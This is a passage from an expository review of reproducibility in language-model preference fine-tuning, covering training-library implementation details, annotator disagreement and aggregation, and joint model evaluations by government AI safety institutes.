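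Masters and colleagues list further differences, mostly from GRPO training on tasks with checkable answers. TRL, verl and OpenRLHF have different defaults for how they average the loss, how far they let probabilities move and whether they drop prompts on which every sampled answer earns the same reward. TRL alone offers five incompatible versions of GRPO. Users reported that OpenRLHF's reward curves diverged on the same seed after a minor update to vLLM, the program that generates the answers. Six users independently reproduced a fault in verl, which inserted an empty "thinking" block into Qwen3's answers during training that was absent during generation.

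*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that PPO's usual limits on update size don't correct the mismatch between the generating and training programs' probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that when researchers made the two programs agree exactly, the trained model solved 73% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 60% under the standard setup. The gain is large for a change that would not appear in any description of the method, but it comes from a single experiment without preference data.

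A clearer case comes from Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. During its development, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, noticed that supervised fine-tuning in their own code gave worse models than training elsewhere. They traced most of the gap to the way a widely used library, Transformers, averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains two answers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, and the summed losses over those tokens are $l_1$ and $l_2$. Processing both answers together gives the first formula below. Processing them one after the other to save memory, a technique called gradient accumulation, gives the second:

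$$L = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

If a batch contains a 10-token answer and a 90-token answer, the short one gets 10% of the weight when the loss is averaged over all tokens, but 50% when it is averaged within each answer first. Gradient accumulation can change this weighting, though most users would expect it to affect only memory use. Two laboratories with the same recipe but different amounts of memory could therefore have weighted their training data differently without knowing it. Lambert and colleagues summed the token losses without dividing and chose a new learning rate to suit.

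### What fully released recipes let outsiders repeat

Lambert and colleagues released the checkpoint after each training stage for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, along with the reward model, datasets, training code and test suite. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the same institute, adds the full pretraining data and training logs. *Olmo 3* (2025) continues the series with separate supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages.

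With such a release, outsiders can rerun the preference stage alone. DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 10 hours on eight H100 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, a run costs about $240, so a university group could afford to repeat it with ten random seeds.

Outsiders can also study each stage without training anything. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss open model, from stage to stage to see when their behaviour changes. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examines whether preference training makes a model's answers more alike. After training, all ten sampled answers to a question fell into a single cluster for 4.0% of questions with Zephyr, an older open model, but for only 0.5% with Tülu 3. The paper attributes the gap to differences between the recipes, but the Tülu 3 checkpoint it used had also been through reinforcement learning. The separately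 released DPO checkpoint would have made a cleaner comparison.

Regenerating the preference data is harder. Lambert and colleagues collected answers from a pool of open and proprietary models and had a dated version of GPT-4o rate them. Others can reuse the preference pairs indefinitely, but can regenerate them only while those models remain available. The team itself had to replace models that were no longer accessible when it adapted an older data pipeline.

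The released models' scores also depend partly on choosing the best run. The team ran supervised fine-tuning at 70 billion parameters with three seeds, which gave average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 across its benchmarks. It kept the best, which was about a point above the mean of the three.

### How often does a detail matter?

These cases prove that a small detail can change a result, but they can't show how often, because people investigate a detail when something has gone wrong and rarely write up the ones that made no difference. Huang and colleagues give good reasons for most of their 25 details, but the only one they report switching on and off in PPO is reward whitening.

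User complaints are no better as a measure, because a fault that makes a model slightly worse without crashing the run may never prompt one. Pan found only 48 reports of training failures among 7,075 discussions in the seven libraries' forums, and 12 of those reports named the mismatch between generating and training programs.

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) used a better design, though outside language models. It compared several implementations of PPO on Atari games, running each one five times per game. A manual analysis found three differences between the best-performing implementations. Two were in the handling of gradients and did not explain the gap in performance. The third was the maximum length of a game, and the learning curves agreed once the researchers set it to the same value in each implementation. Three differences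 are far too few to generalise from, but the method would work for preference fine-tuning. Researchers could list the differences between two libraries, pick some at random and change them one at a time, with enough seeds to detect a small effect.

### What a written recipe must contain

Until someone does that, authors can't know which details are safe to leave out. A list of the main settings is not enough. A usable recipe also needs:

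- **The exact loss.** Tülu 3 used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, with $\beta = 5$. For a 250-token answer, this is equivalent to multiplying the log-ratio by 0.02, so it is weaker than the common DPO setting of 0.1. Anyone who used 5 in ordinary DPO would train a very different model. *The Alignment Tax* gives Tülu 3's $\beta$ as 0.1, which shows how easily the value goes astray even when the original is public.
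- **Every setting in the final run, including defaults and software versions.** In one Tülu 3 experiment, a model that started at 55.7 rose to 57.3 after one pass through the preference data but fell to 53.4 after three. A recipe that omitted the number of passes would leave readers unsure whether the method helps at all.
- **The exact text that the model sees.** This includes truncation, padding, end tokens and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Changing only the template moved the average score of an early Tülu 3 model between 51.6 and 53.0.
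- **Exact file versions.** The developer of a model can replace the files behind its name. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) therefore lists a hash, a fingerprint of the files, for every checkpoint it uses.
- **The rule for choosing the final model.** *Rufus-Air* (2026) names its prompts and reward model and identifies the released checkpoint as the one from iteration 29. Authors should also state how many runs they made and report the scores of those they discarded.
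- **Something to check the code against.** Learning curves from several seeds would help, much as MLPerf's reference runs do for training speed. Authors could also release one recorded batch of prompts, answers and rewards, with the weight changes it should produce. Huang and colleagues had to extract such a record from OpenAI's old program themselves, and it exposed the Adam problem within the first two passes of training.

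## Experiments that change the annotators or how their answers are combined

A second laboratory can copy a recipe's loss, text format and file versions, but if it collects its own preference data, it will ask different people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training models on ratings from different groups. It also varied the rating scale and the rule for combining conflicting ratings. Both of these choices changed the toxicity of the trained models more than replacing men's ratings with women's did, though a paper may cover them in a single sentence.

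### Training on different people's ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the online research platform Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, including hostile ones. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants indicated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. The resulting 27,375 ratings cover 1,761 different answers, so about three people rated each answer.

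Groups rated the same material somewhat differently. The paper describes men's ratings as "18% less toxic" than women's, but the 18% refers to odds, so if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

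The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings, using DPO with LoRA. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no.

| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Average difference over seven models |
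|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The paper's introduction gives these effects as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points, all statistically significant. The effects were also specific to the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

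Conservative and Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous raters may distinguish less sharply between good and bad answers, which would give DPO less to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those of liberal and White participants. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the participants did not rate the trained models. If conservatives had judged the models, those trained on conservatives' ratings might have scored higher than those trained on liberals' ratings.

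### How ratings became preference pairs

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, but the participants rated one answer at a time. For each quality, Ali and colleagues therefore paired a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one. They do not explain how they handled equal ratings. Few participants can have rated two answers to the same prompt, because each saw only five answers, drawn at random. Most pairs presumably compare one person's rating with another's. If one person is stricter than the other, the pair may reflect a difference between the people rather than between the answers.

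The rule for combining ratings can also decide which answer wins. Here is an invented example in which three people rate two answers for toxicity, from 1 (strongly disagree that the answer is toxic) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 |
| Second person | 2 | 3 |
| Third person | 5 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 3 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 2 |

A is less toxic by majority vote and becomes the preferred answer, but B is preferred if the ratings are averaged. A rule that requires full consensus discards both answers, while keeping every rating gives two pairs in favour of A and one in favour of B. Two laboratories with identical ratings could therefore train their models to prefer opposite answers.

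The scale matters for a similar reason. The binary version in the experiment dropped neutral ratings, so the first two people's mild preference for A would be missing from the data.

This table gives the average reduction in toxicity, compared with the same models before fine-tuning:

| Scale | Rule for combining ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
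| Five-point | Average | 0.229 |
| Five-point | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five-point | One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Five-point | Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |
| Three-point | Keep every rating | 0.225 |
| Binary | Keep every rating | 0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than the binary one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among annotators carries useful information that majority voting discards.

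But the amount of data also varied with the method of combining ratings. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings for building pairs, while majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 answers. The unanimity rule removes most of the dataset, because participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The paper doesn't describe any control for dataset size.

The result for averaging is more informative because averaging, like majority vote, leaves one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. However, averaging also hides disagreement among annotators, so a laboratory might get most of the benefit without training on conflicting labels.

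The comparison of scales has further problems. The researchers converted five-point ratings into the coarser scales, and people asked a yes-or-no question from the start may answer differently. The researchers also report almost the same p-value (0.014) for the gap between the five-point and two-point scales as for the gap between the five-point and three-point scales, although the second gap is less than half as large. They call the second result marginal, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

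A final experiment compared training methods on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This difference is about four times the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's, so laboratories studying annotators need to keep the training method fixed.

### What the intervals leave out

The paper does not state how many training seeds it used, and it shows 95% intervals only in its figures. It pools the seven base models with a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives model $i$ the weight

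$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty in that model's own result and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect between models. If the researchers trained each model once, noise from the seed would add to the differences between models and raise $\tau^2$. The pooled interval would then cover at least some of that noise, which makes the result sturdier than a single run.

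The interval does not cover the choice of individual raters, because all seven base models were trained on ratings from the same people. If the study's 138 Black participants happened to be unusual, all seven models would shift in the same direction and the interval would not show it. Researchers could check this by repeatedly splitting the participants at random into two groups, training on each group's ratings and counting how often the gap reaches four or five points. Ali and colleagues do not report such a test. Their experiment shows that changing the raters can change the model, but not how much of the change comes from gender, politics or ethnicity and how much from the particular individuals.

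All the results also depend on one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Two experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time. All seven starting models were "uncensored" versions, with more toxicity to remove than an ordinary chat model would have.

### Disagreement within a group

People in the same demographic group often disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues report agreement about toxicity as Krippendorff's alpha:

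$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the answers. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If real ratings differ 30% of the time and shuffled ones differ 50% of the time, alpha is $1 - 0.3/0.5 = 0.4$. Some versions of alpha count a three-step gap on the rating scale as worse than a one-step gap, and the paper does not specify which version it used.

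Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. Even in the group that agreed most, people disagreed more than half as much as they would have by chance. A laboratory that copies another's mix of genders and political views may therefore still collect quite different labels.

Suppose 60% of a population prefers one answer and 40% the other. If two laboratories each ask three people from that population and take a majority vote, they will get opposite labels 46% of the time. With 25 people each, that falls to 26%. These disagreements come from chance in who is asked, not from a mistake by either laboratory or a change in the population. If the laboratories recorded the share of votes instead, their results would usually be close, at least with the larger samples.

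Disagreement is also common in datasets that laboratories use for preference fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two of them. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, they did so in 24%. (Both figures leave out pairs on which all the preferences were slight.)

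When the researchers read samples of these pairs, they traced most of the disagreement to taste or to ambiguous prompts. Length contributed to the disagreement in about 40% of cases. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Reward models barely reflect these disagreements between annotators. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when the annotators agreed and 1.22 apart when they disagreed. Training on every individual judgement did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning may therefore push the policy strongly towards one side of a question that divides annotators evenly, and which side could depend on whom the laboratory recruited.

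Preference data can also make people look more alike than they are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If both candidate answers reflect the same values, annotators can't show that their own values differ by choosing between them. Two pools of annotators could therefore agree on one set of pairs and disagree on a more varied set.

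### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators' answers do not reflect real preferences, contrary to what has been assumed so far. People often answer even when they have no view on the question. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

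They claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

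The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half therefore makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy. If one laboratory filters its annotators this way and another does not, the first will probably train a model that refuses more.

The paper's appendix describes the test behind the 18.6% figure as drawing five annotators at a time and comparing their majority label with the full pool's label. Seventeen prompts flipped with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. The figure needs some care because the appendix does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6% or give the number that would flip between two random halves.

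The measure itself also has a problem, because prompts within one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a mild question about self-harm a 5 and a dangerous one a 95 gets a high ratio without any contradiction, so some of the "inconsistent" annotators may just draw finer distinctions. The repeated and reworded prompts are better evidence, though there are few of them and one researcher decided which wordings were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency, so a laboratory can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

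A person's judgement may also depend on working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability of preferring such an answer, $f$ the share of judgements made under stress and $\delta$ the change that stress causes. The average probability in the data is then

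$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one of their illustrations, a fifth of judgements shift by 15 points, which moves the average from 50% to 53%. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and training could enlarge it. If the reward model fits the new probability exactly, the score difference grows by 0.12. In the exact solution to the training objective, with $\beta = 0.1$, that would make the odds of the comforting answer about 3.3 times as high.

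These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data. If the effect is real, laboratories that hire annotators through the same contractor could share a shift, just as laboratories that use the same judge model share its bias.

### What developers disclose about annotators

An outside laboratory needs to know who the annotators were before it can recruit similar ones. *Position* by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), which shares its short title with another paper, cites Chalkidis's finding that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

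Many datasets also leave out information about disagreement between annotators. HelpSteer2 at first gave only the annotators' average scores and excluded the pairs on which they disagreed most. Its developers have since released the individual judgements, which made the work of Zhang and colleagues possible. For older data, such as OpenAI's summarisation batches, the gaps may be permanent. The same reward model can be accurate on some of those batches and close to guessing on others.

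*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two papers from 2022 that show why the details matter. OpenAI selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft minimum of 75%, and stated that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Both companies could truthfully have written that people compared answers for helpfulness, even though they had asked those people to do different jobs.

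### Error or legitimate difference?

In the variance model from ring trials, every difference between laboratories is unwanted. Xu and colleagues object to treating annotators' disagreement this way. They distinguish mistakes, such as a misclick or misread instruction, from variation that reflects people's values, and argue that datasets should preserve the second for its own sake. Ghafouri and colleagues reply, in effect, that a laboratory should first check whether an answer expresses any value at all.

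The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of ratings. Asking the same person again helps to distinguish the two kinds. If someone rates a greeting 10 the first time and 100 the second, their ratings contain little worth preserving. If two people give opposite answers and both repeat them a month later, the disagreement is probably real.

A third possibility is that the two people understood the question differently, which repeating it can't detect. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, and both will answer consistently. The laboratory has then collected values for two measurands under one name, and it needs to rewrite the question.

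Whether a real disagreement is a problem depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, like a small legislature whose decisions count because its members represent the public. Each role calls for a different comparison between laboratories:

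| Role of the annotators | What a gap between two pools means | What the laboratories should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | At least one pool has misunderstood the designers | Each pool's labels with labels written by the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | At least one pool is wrong | Each pool's labels with an independently established answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | Sampling error if both pools come from one community, otherwise possibly a real difference | The share of votes for each answer, community by community |
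| Exercising authority | Two groups have made different decisions | How each laboratory chose its pool and whether it followed the pool's decisions |

One prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues asks which concepts the model would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused, and the other treated the prompt as an interesting design question. A laboratory that recruits 100 people in a country that has had a recent coup might find that 35 of them prefer the answer that engages, while a laboratory that recruits 100 people in a country with no such history might find that 70 do. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large between two samples from one population. If each laboratory takes a majority vote, the first will train its model to refuse and the second will train its model to help.

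If the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement, somebody has to state what the designers want. If a guide shared by the laboratories said that political fiction is acceptable, most of the first pool would have applied it wrongly, and their laboratory could train them with worked examples. Without a shared guide, each pool might be faithfully following its own laboratory's designers, in which case the gap between the pools would reflect a difference between the designers.

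The question could also be factual, such as whether the answer would help anyone plan a real coup. Then the two majorities can't both be right, and people with relevant expertise should settle the matter rather than a vote across all 200 annotators, most of whom might share the same mistake.

If the laboratories want to know what people find acceptable, both results can be correct, and the difference between 35% and 70% would then reflect a difference between the two countries. The average, 52.5%, would describe neither country. To test whether their methods agree, the laboratories should recruit annotators from the same country, or each should recruit from both.

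On the authority view, laboratories should not correct the gap. The people in each country have decided how a model should behave, and a laboratory that retrained them until their answers matched would take that decision away. Two laboratories could still check each other's procedures by asking whether each pool of annotators was representative and whether anyone removed annotators for giving unwelcome answers.

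Coyne argues that some combinations of annotator roles are incoherent. For example, a developer can't present its annotators as representatives of the public and also drop those who disagree with its researchers. High agreement between annotators is a sensible target when they extend a policy or report a fact, but a poor one when they represent a divided population.

One model may need all three roles, so Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Laboratories could also separate these qualities when they compare results. They could require matching labels on whether a medicine dose is correct, use one company's guide for tone, and report votes on political refusals separately for each country. A single win rate mixes all of these, so laboratories with different win rates could not tell from them whether to correct their annotators or accept the difference.

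## One model tested by several institutes

Even if two laboratories agreed on annotators, code and seeds and produced the same trained model, they would still have to test it. A finished model is the easiest item to circulate in a ring trial, because every participant can receive the same file. Government institutes have run several roughly similar trials since 2024, and in the first, their scores for a single model differed by up to nine points.

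### Three institutes and one open model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. They and their counterparts elsewhere had formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which treated the tests as practice for joint work. The network chose public benchmarks even though strong models already scored near the top of some of them.

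On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, each institute put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. Even so, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the US score was 96.4%, a difference of about 86 of the test's 1,319 problems.

The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the way the code extracted answers from the model's text and to the limit on how many tokens the model could write. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If the model ends with "she earns $18 for 5 hours" and the code takes the last number, it records 5 instead of 18. If the model needs 400 tokens to reach its answer and the software stops it at 300, the code has no answer to record. After the debugging, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

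| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging (%) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer is in the model's answer). If the reference is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An instruction to give the shortest possible answer can therefore raise a model's score even if the model already understood the passage.

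The UK and Singapore institutes both gave the model basic instructions, to which Singapore added four examples and the UK added none. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt. Only the US institute ran a third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages, so those results can't be compared between institutes.

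### Faults, choices and error bars

Singapore's first mathematics score was too low because a fault in the team's set-up missed some correct answers. The differences on SQuAD 2.0 came from the choices the teams made. The UK score measures how the model does with a plain request, and the US score with a carefully engineered one. The average of all three scores would be 77.8, which doesn't describe the model's performance under any of the set-ups. The exercise also can't show how much each choice contributed, because the US and UK prompts differed in both the reasoning and the instructions.

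The UK's mathematics score stayed 1.6 points below the US score after the debugging. The network does not explain the gap, but it may be because the UK institute apparently used different worked examples.

The institutes looked for faults and corrected them after seeing each other's results, which proficiency tests forbid. They had reason to investigate a low score, but a fault that happened to produce 96% might have gone unnoticed. The standard deviation of the three mathematics scores fell from 3.4 points before the debugging to 0.9 after it. The first figure roughly indicates how much scores vary when institutes work separately, and the second how closely they can agree when institutes work together. The network deserves credit for publishing both. It also suggested that institutes register their methods in advance, which would make it easier to tell a fault from a deliberate choice.

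None of the published error bars would have warned a reader about these gaps. The bars for mathematics match the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, which for the UK score gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.948 \times 0.052}{1319}} = 0.006$$

or 0.6 points. This covers only the choice of problems, which was the same for all three institutes. A parsing fault or a weak prompt pushes the score in the same direction on any set of problems.

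Statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps explain what the institutes' error bars mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The institutes' bars suit generalized accuracy but are too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the only randomness comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question.

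NIST suggests analysing results with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. It tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. On two reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%, but for different reasons. The word problems about tables varied widely in difficulty, and the models answered each one fairly consistently. The questions in a logic task were closer in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. A laboratory would therefore learn more about noise by repeating questions from the logic task than by repeating the word problems.

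This split still leaves out the laboratory. The same kind of model could include it:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a + d_i + B_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the language model answers question $i$ correctly when institute $j$ tests it, $a$ is the language model's general ability, $d_i$ is the easiness of the question and $B_j$ is the effect of the institute, as in the variance model of a ring trial. Estimating $B_j$ well would require more than three institutes to share their results question by question.

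### Testing in other languages and testing agents

The second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran all the main tests of privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A judge model graded the answers, and experts from each participating country checked its grades in their own languages.

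The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language, reviewers found that the detailed guides left room for interpretation. Humans checked only one run per language, and some languages had few reviewers, so the exercise doesn't separate the automated judge's errors from differences between reviewers.

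Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. This is closer to a ring trial, but the network did not publish figures for the differences. For the cybersecurity tests, members agreed on prompts and software at the start and spent less time reconciling results afterwards. However, a bug in the shared software could shift every institute's score at once, as it could in a shared training library.

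The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two judge models graded the agents' actions. On average, one disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and for most languages both were more lenient than the annotators.

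Two institutes whose judges each disagree with people on 23% of transcripts could still report very different pass rates. Suppose people pass 40 transcripts out of 100. If a judge fails 23 of those 40 and agrees with people on the rest, its pass rate is 17%. If it instead passes 23 that people failed, its pass rate is 63%.

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the institutes first ran a common baseline and then varied the settings one by one. One model became less accurate as they raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of its outputs, while the other hardly changed. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. The two models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A better model might have worked around these faults, so the failures can't be attributed entirely to them. Still, an institute whose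 computers had fewer faults could have reported higher scores.

Singapore's and South Korea's institutes later built their test environments separately, instead of sharing software, to see whether this affected the findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office and personal tasks that both institutes ran on three agents. The institutes first agreed on the scenarios and on the main features of the agent and the grading. In both environments, another language model played the user. Korea's version required the agent to call this simulated user as a tool, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the simulated user. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

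The environments differed in several ways at once, so a gap between their results would not point to a particular cause. The safety scores are also hard to compare. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so Baek and colleagues left out safety criteria that the agent never had a chance to break, and counted these cases separately. Suppose an agent faces ten criteria in one environment and breaks three, for a safety score of 70%. If it gets stuck early in the other environment, faces only four criteria and breaks one, it scores 75% and looks safer only because it did less.

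Two institutes can evaluate a model together without measuring how much their results differ. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave one set of results for a Chinese model. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and the successor to the US safety institute.) The model solved a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If each institute had reported its own attempts, readers could have begun to judge how well the institutes agree.

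### Rerunning published scores

Researchers outside government have found similar gaps. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on tests with the same name can differ by up to 20 points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers investigated conflicting scores for a Llama model on a general knowledge test and found that groups had used different harnesses. Harnesses are the programs that run a test and grade the answers, and more than two dozen exist.

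IBM Research is helping to build EveryEvalEver, a public database that records test results in one format. Its team reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard and compared the scores with the official ones. Most results matched well, and the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure. This is encouraging, but HELM publishes its prompts and code, while most scores come with much less information. In the database, developers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time and disclosed important settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time.

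Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured how much such settings affect scores on a test of whether models call software tools correctly. They ran five unchanged models with ten seeds each. Scores were fairly stable when the task took one exchange, but varied by up to about 3% in longer conversations because an early difference affects everything that follows.

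Formatting had a larger effect. A laboratory can pass earlier turns to the model as separate messages, in the model's own format, or paste the whole conversation into one message. Given the same information, three models scored about 6–8% higher on multi-turn tasks when the turns were separate. Adding a few lines of instructions also helped, and for one small model the gain was at least comparable to what researchers usually attribute to reinforcement learning. If a laboratory tests its starting model with a poor prompt and its trained model with a good one, it could mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

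### The judge model as an instrument

Mathematics problems have right answers, so an institute can find a grading fault by reading the transcript. A judge model usually scores the results of preference fine-tuning, such as tone or helpfulness. Laboratories often check one judge against another, but this comparison misses any error that both judges share.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 judges on two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. Some were variants of the same model. The most informative part of the study covers 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life, each rated by five judge models and three people. The table gives the average correlation between two raters:

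| Quality rated | Two judge models | A judge model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

For the last two qualities, which the study treats as subjective, judge models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models agreed with people much less. For the first quality, where a rater can check the answer against definite requirements, the difference between these levels of agreement was much smaller.

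To see how this can happen, suppose that every rating has a part that all raters of that kind share and a part peculiar to the individual. Judge models may share a liking for complete, fluent answers. People in a village may share a concern about whether they can afford the treatment that an answer recommends. An answer that lists five specialists would please every judge and annoy every villager. A standard correction for noisy ratings estimates the correlation between the two shared parts:

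$$\rho = \frac{r_{JP}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\; r_{PP}}}$$

Here $r_{JP}$ is the correlation between a judge and a person, $r_{JJ}$ between two judges and $r_{PP}$ between two people. With the figures in the table, $\rho$ is 0.83 for meeting the requirements, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for acceptable language.

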